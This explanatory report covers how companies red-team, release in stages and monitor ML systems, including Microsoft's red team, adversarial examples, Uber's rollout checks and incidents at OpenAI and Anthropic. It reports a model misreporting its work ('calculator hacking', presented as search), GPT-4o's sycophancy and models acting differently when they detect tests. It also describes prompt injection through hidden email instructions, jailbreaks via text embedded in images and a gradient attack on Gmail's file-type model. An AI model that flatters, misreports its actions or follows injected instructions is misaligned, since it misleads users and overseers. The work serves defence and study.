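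The team describes each case by the system, the person involved, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For example, a scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions, and an assistant that summarises email follows them and shows its user a malicious link. The technique is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads. The weakness is that language models have trouble separating their user's instructions from other text. The impact might be stolen data.

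Harmful output can also reach users who mean no harm. The team held long conversations with chatbots, posing as users who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. It is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for acceptable responses. In another test, it asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user meets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, and they complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

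Microsoft built a program called PyRIT to produce variations of a prompt, send them and score the answers. The same prompt can get different answers, so repeating it many times helps to estimate how often it causes a failure. People still choose which risks to test and judge the difficult cases, and Microsoft's red team brings in experts for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a common set of questions. A red team can find a kind of harm that nobody has written questions about yet.

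Simple attacks often worked. One model that accepts text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image. In another operation, the team combined several handwritten prompts, each exploiting a different part of a product, and extracted private user data. A third product had a flaw in an outdated video-processing component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Making the model safer would not have fixed this flaw, so the product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

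From cases like these, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that testers should try simple techniques first and attack the whole product. They consider more mathematical attacks on the model alone powerful but often impractical, because these need a lot of computing and usually full access to the model. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth, since they don't expect any product to become unbreakable. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair before release.

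Microsoft selected these cases from tests of its own products. Its account doesn't include the share of products that failed or the share of weaknesses that product teams fixed, and it doesn't compare simple and mathematical attacks side by side. It is good evidence that simple attacks work on real products, but weaker evidence that mathematical attacks would have added little.

### Research on adversarial examples

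The mathematical attacks come from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In the standard version for images, the attacker starts with a picture *x* whose correct label is *y* and looks for a small change *δ* that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with every pixel value changed by at most 8/255

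Here f is the model and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attack may change each value by at most 8, which people hardly notice. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the error, and the attack repeatedly makes small changes in that direction. The effects of these changes add up because an ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

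The limit of 8/255 gave researchers a clear problem for comparing defences, but attackers outside the laboratory don't have to stay within it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from company case studies that attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. One case covered 100 phishing pages that had apparently fooled a learned detector. As Bullwinkel and colleagues retell it, the attackers had cropped, masked or stretched logos. These changes could be visible as long as victims still recognised the bank.

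Cost explains much of this. Suppose a spammer can get past a filter by rewording messages for $10 or by computing an adversarial example for $1,000. A defence that doubles the cost of the adversarial example makes no difference to a spammer who can still reword messages. Researchers also often study models in isolation, although in practice models sit inside longer processing pipelines, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*.

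The record of real attacks is poor evidence of how serious the threat is, and could understate or overstate it. Companies know only about the attacks they noticed, so the record may omit subtle ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also reviews published "real-world" cases and finds that academics staged some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to carry out such attacks maliciously.

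### Why companies leave defences out

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on these attacks and defences in six years, and cited a survey in which almost 90 percent of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why. Nearly half hadn't heard of such attacks, and only one had put a defence in place. Mink and colleagues trace this to three factors.

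Practitioners had little reason or opportunity to learn about attacks on models. They learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which almost never included such attacks. One said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Those who tried to read the research found it hard to follow and harder to apply.

Practitioners also couldn't assess their own risk. They tested for accuracy and unusual inputs, but only one had checked a model against deliberate attack, and none monitored for attacks after release. Being able to query a model can be enough for an attacker to construct a misleading input. One participant, whose company let outside customers query its models, believed an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems.

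The third factor is how companies organise and reward the work. Machine learning and security teams rarely worked together, and each could assume that the other was responsible for the model. Deadlines were short. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one participant said a bank would refuse to accept this because it would lose the bank money.

Mink and colleagues treat the missing defences as a problem to solve, and cite real attacks on a malware-scanning service and on a payment company's face recognition. But they recruited through a freelancing site, and many participants forecast sales or prices, where it is hard to see what an attacker would gain. The one participant who worked with specialists in attacks on models was a defence contractor, who said his team saw such attacks "all the time". Some of the others may have been right to spend their time elsewhere, but a team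 that can't assess its risk can't know whether that choice is right.

### What has changed by 2026

Gmail's malware checks use a small model called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and help send it to a suitable scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the wrong scanner examines the file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based method to fool Magika in 90 percent of cases by changing only 13 bytes of a malicious file. With the Gmail team's permission, they also showed that such files could get past the entire system.

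They then looked for a defence that Gmail could use. The usual one is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked examples to the training data. Training against changes of 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90. At Gmail's scale, even a small loss affects millions of people, so the bank's objection in the interviews was serious. The team instead scrambled the input with a secret key before it reached the private model, so that attackers could no longer rely on the public copy. Even an attacker with a lot of computing power then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Google put this defence into Gmail.

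Gmail met the conditions for a gradient-based attack that practitioners usually find missing. People who send malware have a strong motive to attack it, and Google had published the model, so anyone could compute gradients on an exact copy. The attack also exploited the whole product, as Microsoft's red team recommends. But it was a demonstration by researchers, who write that very few real attackers have used gradients to harm a product.

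Opinion has changed less in other areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats a point from earlier work by Apruzzese that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that most defences take a lot of resources for little benefit. The repeated point shows that the view has lasted, but it doesn't come from a new search for such attacks.

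Few companies have researchers who specialise in attacks and can work directly with a product team, as Google did with the Gmail team. There is little recent evidence about more ordinary companies. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. This fits the divide Mink and colleagues described, but 12 people are too few to show whether it has narrowed.

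### The case for studying attacks early

Attack researchers can accept most of this and still defend their work. Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, gives three aims: models that are more robust in general, models that withstand the worst possible attack, and models that withstand practical attacks. Only the last depends on what attackers do today. Rando and colleagues add that researchers always knew small pixel changes were a simplified problem, and studied them because the problem was hard enough to drive progress and because a model that fails this test can't be robust against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

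On this view, early work prepares the field for attacks that become practical later. The Gmail case gives this view some support, since Nasr and colleagues adapted a method from earlier research on attacking language models. Researchers had also learned to test defences against attackers who adapt to them before language models became the main target. Such attackers broke more than 50 published defences in those years, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *The Attacker Moves Second* applied the same lesson to chatbots and agents, after many developers of new defences had neglected it.

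The early work's approach to testing seems to have carried over better than its defences or attack methods. Rando and colleagues concede that the problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, so there are few defences to reuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* also found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and generally recommends automated search and human testers instead, which is close to Microsoft's advice.

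That way of testing now takes substantial resources. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicted that many researchers would lack the resources to independently check defences for language models. The team that broke the 12 defences included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. A company buying a filter for its chatbot can rarely run such tests itself, but it can ask the supplier whether the people who tested the filter knew how it worked and were free to change their attacks.

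## Releasing in stages and rolling back

Careful companies release a new version in stages because, even if it has passed every test, no real user has tried it yet. They usually run several checks before the first small release, and they keep the old version ready in case they have to go back to it. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, published in October 2025, describes the whole sequence at Uber. The company's shared machine learning platform supports more than 400 uses and serves over 15 million predictions a second at peak. Teams retrain many of its models daily or weekly, so the platform has to do much of the checking automatically.

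### Checks on data and code

Uber's platform checks incoming data for values of the wrong type, shifts in distribution, and changes in the number of distinct values. Teams must also mark missing values as missing. If a team stored a missing waiting time as zero, the model would treat it as an instant pickup. Teams must fill in missing values the same way in live operation as in training. The platform raises an alert when it finds a problem, and in high-risk cases it can block the release.

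Uber tracks how much of its shared code is covered by unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces), but its work so far has focused mostly on data. These checks miss data that is well formed but misleading. The healthcare model that used past costs as a stand-in for medical need could have passed all of them.

### Replaying past use

The team next runs the new model on records of past use and compares it with the current one. This can expose a decline that an overall average hides, such as worse predictions in a single city. A candidate that does worse goes back to its developers. But the old model's decisions affected what was recorded. If it blocked a payment as fraudulent, nobody may know whether the payment was legitimate, in which case the test can't show whether a new model would be right to allow it.

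Chatbots need a different kind of replay, because most conversations have no recorded right answer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate write a new one. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Candidates seem unable to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all conversations from conventional tests. Replay therefore reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test.

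The forecasts by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For types of forbidden content whose live rate rose or fell by at least that factor, the replay predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with a browsing tool and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce.

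### Running unseen beside the current model

In shadow running, the platform sends live requests to both the current model and the new one, shows users only the current model's answer, and logs both answers. This tests the new model on current data and real traffic. Uber's automatic version checks for a shift in the predictions, while a more flexible version lets teams write their own checks. The delivery company DoorDash uses a similar practice for fraud models and calls it "dark shipping" (Nugman, 2022).

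A shift in predictions shows that the models differ, but not which one is right. Shadow running also can't show how people would respond to the new model, because they never see its output. For example, if the new model sets higher fares, shadow running can't show how many riders would refuse them.

By October 2025, over 75 percent of Uber's critical online uses of machine learning included shadow testing, and the company planned to reach all of them by the end of the year. Uber defines the practice generously, giving full credit to teams that run their own experiments on business measures, such as the share of people who complete a booking. Those experiments presumably expose real users to the new model, which shadow testing is meant to avoid.

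AI agents are harder to test in the background alongside the current version because they take actions, and if both versions ran, both might send the same email. OpenAI therefore replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

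### The first users

Uber then sends a small share of live traffic to the new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places closely monitored use by OpenAI staff between research and release to customers. Either kind of limited release protects people only if harm shows up before the release expands.

Suppose each request independently causes a certain harm with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the company needs

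(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests therefore takes about 300,000 requests to find.

A product with a million requests a day would need 30 days at 1 percent of traffic, or three days at 10 percent, to collect 300,000 requests. If the company spent one day at each level and then released to everyone, it would have collected only 110,000. It would then have a one in three chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests before the full release. Uber can move faster because it has more traffic. If its peak traffic were spread evenly over 400 uses of machine learning, a 1 percent release of one model would collect 300,000 predictions in about 13 minutes.

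Evidence accumulates much more slowly for cars. Twenty robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would need about 200 years to have a 95% chance of encountering a serious harm that occurs on average once every 100 million miles. A small release can reveal frequent problems, but a company such as Waymo has to assess the risk of rare crashes mainly by other means before it approves a release.

The 3/p rule also works only if someone recognises the harm when it happens. If monitoring catches one case in ten, the company needs ten times as many requests. A single case also doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version would have caused three cases on average in the same period and the new one causes six. The old version would produce six or more about 8 percent of the time, so the team could easily attribute the difference to chance.

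Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they audited live conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 replies, they could be confident of catching behaviour that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. The 3/p rule would have put that figure at once in 233,000 for the same number of replies.

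Some harms can't be seen in any single request. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or a model may get slightly worse at everything. If an agent's success rate fell from 50 to 47 percent, no individual failure would look unusual, and a team would need more than 4,000 tasks with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

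### Widening the release and going back

As the release widens, Uber's platform automatically rolls back to the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross set limits. These triggers are good at detecting operational problems, but they might miss a model that gives wrong answers quickly on hardware that is working normally. Uber also monitors the quality of predictions, and alerts can prompt its engineers to act. Rolling back restores the software but can't undo what the new version did, such as an email an agent sent.

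A change can also become more harmful after it has passed its own release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in August and September 2025 in the software that serves its Claude models. One fault at first misrouted 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, sending them to servers set up for much longer inputs. Three weeks later, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

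Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, spot checks and small first releases, but its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting because the results were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Two other faults overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

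Changes outside the model itself can cause the same trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes from March and April 2026, including a line in the system prompt that told the model to write less. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the line. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

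Another of the three changes, meant to save computation, had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. An unrelated change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at one stage for a while.

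Uber tries to make such precautions routine by scoring them. Its readiness score combines four measures:

- the share of live models that teams evaluated offline in the past 30 days
- the share of releases that went through shadow running
- how much of the code the unit tests cover
- the share of live models with active performance monitoring and alerts

By mid-2025, over 75 percent of Uber's critical models had scored "Intermediate" or higher. The score measures whether safeguards are in place, so a model can score well and still make bad predictions. Uber says it now notices declines within hours instead of days. That is probably better evidence that the safeguards help, but Uber doesn't report how many bad releases they stopped.

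### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and gave too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the training and the release decision in much more detail.

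After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write replies and scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

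Changing how much each training signal counts can push a model towards flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

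The offline tests, including the behaviour tests, generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

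OpenAI then compared the versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Such comparisons use measures like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this was a weak check on a model that OpenAI had just trained partly on the same kind of ratings. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but wouldn't have shown whether that approval was warranted.

Experienced staff also talk with every candidate before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Before this update, they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

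OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra trial phase with volunteer users for some releases. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

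The replay method that OpenAI described in 2026 includes emotional reliance among its 20 categories, so the company can now estimate the rate of something close to what its testers sensed. The estimates are still unreliable. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's rate of 12.6, but the live rate was 32.1. The replay produces only one new reply per conversation, so it might miss habits that build up between a model and its users. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating longer exchanges did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

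## Monitoring a system in use

A conventional program often crashes or returns an error when it fails, but a learned model that gets worse usually keeps returning answers in the right format and at the normal speed, and people keep acting on them. Detecting the decline directly requires comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which may arrive weeks later or never. Companies therefore also monitor indirect signs, such as changes in the mix of inputs, but these can trigger false alarms or miss a real decline.

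### Late answers and silent failures

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers from different companies about the live models they were responsible for, in products including chatbots, self-driving cars and banking services. An engineer in finance said, "I have no idea how well [models] actually perform on live data." That engineer's team got the correct answers it needed to check predictions at least two weeks late, and sometimes not at all. With that delay, a model that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make at least 140,000 before the team could check the first one.

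Engineers who had worked on recommendations had less trouble with monitoring, because users either click on a suggestion or ignore it. A click shows only that someone was interested, much as a thumbs-up showed OpenAI only that someone liked a reply. In other products, acting on a prediction changes the outcome. If a hospital model correctly warns of sepsis and doctors treat the patient in time, the sepsis may never develop, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

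Some companies pay people to supply the missing answers. One hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. At that rate, if the model's error rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the company would need roughly nine days of labels to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even a serious bug may leave no obvious trace. An engineer at a self-driving car company described a code change that accidentally swapped two variables in the training procedure. Training accuracy stayed high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code closely. Simple checks on the data catch cruder faults, such as a table that should cover 50 US states but contains only 40.

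### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

Engineers use the word "drift" for two different changes. If *x* stands for a model's inputs and *y* for the correct answer, the cases that a live system meets follow a joint distribution with two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Input drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a bank might use a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. If more young people start applying, the inputs have drifted. If a large local employer closes and people who would have repaid last year now default, that is concept drift, even if this year's applications look just like last year's.

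The bank can measure input drift immediately because it already has the loan applications. To detect concept drift, it usually has to wait for people to repay or default. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Of these, 37 were academic, and most of the others came from practitioners and software vendors. Input drift was among the properties these sources monitored most often, while only two monitored concept drift. The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because many sources track accuracy, and concept drift would show up as lower accuracy once the outcomes were known.

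### The population stability index

Banks often measure input drift with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides an input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share expected from earlier data:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a bin's contribution is never negative. Here is an invented example for the bank:

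| Applicant's age | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 45% | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.203 |
| 30 to 50 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Over 50 | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |

The contributions add up to about 0.30, so this bank would get an alert. A rule of thumb quoted in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) treats a value above 0.25 as a substantial change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a small one, and a value below 0.1 as no substantial change.

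An alert that the mix of applicants has changed may not matter. Suppose a bank opens a branch near a university and gets more young applicants. If the model's error rate is 5 percent in every age group, the overall error rate will still be 5 percent.

Suppose the ages stay exactly as expected, but the share of borrowers under 30 who default rises from 4 to 12 percent. If 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 loans went to people under 30, the bank has 240 defaults in that group instead of 80. The index for age is zero, and the index for every other input could be zero too, because the applications haven't changed.

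The thresholds are also the same regardless of sample size. With ten bins and only 100 new cases, the index exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time even when nothing has changed. A rare bin can also have a large effect. One that grows from 0.5 to 8 percent of cases adds 0.21 to the index by itself, and one that becomes empty makes the index infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes calculating a standard error for the index and using a statistical test instead of fixed thresholds.

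That would help with small samples, but a test can be too sensitive with large ones. If the bank compared two periods with a million cases each, an index of 0.001 would be highly significant, although the rule of thumb puts the threshold for a change at 0.1. To decide how much drift matters, the bank still needs to know how drift affects the model's errors.

### Alert fatigue

A company with many models may put an alert on every input and every output. Suppose it has 200 monitors, and each raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days:

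200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day

If the monitors are independent, at least one raises a false alarm on 87 percent of days. If a real fault occurs once every 50 days, engineers will get about 100 false alarms for each real one. An engineer who spends half an hour on each alarm will spend about 50 hours to find one fault, and may well start ignoring the alarms.

The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed described this happening. One estimated that 90 percent of alerts needed no immediate action and said, "You typically ignore most alerts." Another said that new colleagues "freak out" in their first two turns on call, so they begin by shadowing someone who knows the patterns. That engineer's company was also building a tool to predict which alerts people would act on. Such a tool learns from past behaviour, so it could hide a kind of alert that engineers had wrongly ignored.

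If the company set its thresholds so that each monitor raised a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of days, it would get one false alarm every five days across all its monitors, but it would miss more of the smaller faults. Several engineers said that the people who had set the thresholds later left, and that nobody else could interpret the thresholds. Alarms also tend to come in groups, because one late delivery of data can set off dozens of monitors. The review by Naveed and colleagues lists combining such alarms as an open problem.

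### A survey of practitioners

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They recruited 63 through social media, mostly by direct message on LinkedIn, and 28 through a paid survey site. Nine of the 25 survey questions were open-ended.

| Topic | Answers |
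|---|---|
| Had met problems in live systems | 70% |
| Monitored live systems | 77% (47% automatically, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback, 2% by a mixture) |
| Problems met | Quality of outputs 38%, slow responses 25%, infrastructure 14%, security and privacy 11%, fairness 8% |
| Time to find and fix a problem | Under a day 16%, one or two days 44%, three to five days 23%, a week or more 16% |
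| Difficulties with monitoring | Extra work and cost 40%, setting up monitors 31%, connecting them to the system 21%, poor or missing data 8% |

About three quarters of those who monitored their systems had run into problems, compared with about half of those who didn't. People who have had problems may be more likely to set up monitoring, but some of those who didn't monitor had probably had problems without noticing.

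Only 34 percent of participants, about 31 people, responded to the question about difficulties, so the last row is weak evidence. A lack of correct answers seems a minor concern in the survey, but the finance engineer who waited two weeks for them called this "the number one problem". The two studies reached different people. More than three quarters of the survey's participants were in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and generative AI was the technique they most often reported using.

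The 77 percent figure is also a share of people rather than models, so someone who monitors one model and neglects four others counts as monitoring. It could therefore be consistent with an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited by Naveed and colleagues, which found that most live models had no monitoring at all.

### Velocity, visibility and versioning

Shankar and colleagues concluded that successful teams need what they call velocity, visibility and versioning. Velocity means trying ideas and fixing faults quickly. Visibility means that everyone involved can see how the whole system is doing, from incoming data to business results. Versioning means tracking every version of the data, code, models and rules, so that a team can compare versions or go back to an earlier one. An earlier version of the same study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022),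 listed validation instead of visibility. Validation means testing changes as early as possible.

Many of the engineers relied on velocity to deal with drift, retraining their models as often as every hour or as rarely as every few months. None had a scientific way of choosing the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". Most weren't worried about slow, natural drift, because they expected the next retraining to correct it. They worried more about sudden faults such as missing or corrupted data, which retraining can make worse by training the model on bad examples. And if the correct answers take two weeks to arrive, even a model retrained this morning has learned nothing about changes in the past two weeks.

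Quick repairs can conflict with versioning. One team's model failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. Correcting the training data would have taken a lot of work, so an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Another team's customer service chatbot tended to invent opening hours, so engineers blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time. Such rules pile up, and one engineer considered them too risky to remove even after the model improved, because other parts of the system might depend on them. Someone assessing the chatbot's safety would have to examine the rules as well as the model.

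The study is better evidence about keeping products running than about preventing harm, because the researchers interviewed only engineers and did not ask specifically about risk or fairness. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before most of today's chatbots existed.

### Monitors that act on a single input

The population stability index needs many cases, so a company may calculate it once a day, but a car approaching a pedestrian has to judge the current image immediately. Safety-critical products therefore use runtime monitors that check each input as it arrives, such as the image check in the emergency brake that Borg and colleagues built.

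One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images. This network is usually worse at rebuilding images unlike those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Engineers choose how large the difference must be to trigger the monitor. A simpler check uses the main model's confidence, but models can be very confident about images unlike anything in their training data.

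Neither check directly measures whether the model is wrong. The monitor may reject an image that the detector got right, as with the man in the rain cape, and the detector may miss a pedestrian in an ordinary image.

The company also has to decide what happens when the monitor raises an alert. An emergency braking system can leave the braking to the driver, preferably with a warning. A driverless car can slow down and stop, though stopping in a fast lane creates a new hazard. A hospital tool can withhold its score, so that staff decide as they would without it. Some of the engineers in the interviews kept an older or simpler model to fall back on. Each response needs its own hazard analysis.

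In the emergency brake, the monitor's false alarms add to the missed pedestrians. Suppose the detector misses 5 percent of pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 3 percent of the images the detector got right. Together they miss about 7.9 percent (5 + 0.95 × 3), which is above the 7 percent that Borg and colleagues allowed for the detector.

If a monitor hands control to the driver whenever it rejects an image, frequent false alarms would soon lead drivers to switch the system off. At ten images a second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so a false alarm on one image in 1,000 would mean 36 an hour. Engineers could require five rejections in a row before the handover, but the fifth image arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time. This might not remove many false alarms, since an odd-looking road surface could trigger the monitor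 in every image.

### How researchers test these detectors

Academic researchers who study how to detect unfamiliar inputs typically train a model on one collection of pictures, such as animals and vehicles, and then mix in pictures from another, such as house numbers. They usually measure the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. This measure works well for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold for flagging inputs. A company has to set a threshold to use a detector, which is hard because unfamiliar inputs are rare.

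Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of familiar ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. On the road, perhaps one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Among a million images, the detector would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 50,000, so about one alarm in 500 would be correct.

Telling house numbers from animals is also much easier than telling a familiar road in fog from the same road in clear weather. The test doesn't include a fallback, so it can't show whether using the detector would prevent more harm than it causes. To find out, a company would have to replay recorded drives or run simulations with the whole car, and count the crashes avoided and the new hazards created.

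Monitoring methods in general are rarely tested in live use. The review by Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled ones, and nine reported tests in live production. Live tests were more common in academic sources, where eight of 24 reported them, compared with one of the 54 other sources, many of which were vendors' websites. But the review selected work about production systems, so it leaves out most laboratory research on unfamiliar inputs.

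### Monitoring language models

The population stability index doesn't suit a chatbot well, because text doesn't fall naturally into bins. Engineers can convert each message into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then compare this month's lists with last month's. Few of the sources in the review do this. More often, a second language model judges the replies, or a filter blocks some of them before they reach the user. An AI agent can take an unsafe step and still give a harmless final answer, so the monitor has to track all of the agent's actions.

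Most monitoring still seems to be basic. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of a language model's output in live use, beyond counting errors and measuring delays. Participants in the 2025 survey said they often monitored generative AI by hand because they couldn't find suitable automatic tools.

Vendors sell many such tools, but the review found little evidence of how well they work. Coralogix says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise says that it monitors more than 10 billion predictions. These figures show how widely companies use the tools, but a widely used tool could still miss most failures. Sentry says that its customers resolve incidents 20 to 30 percent faster, which is more useful to a buyer, but the review lists this too as a claim without a formal evaluation.

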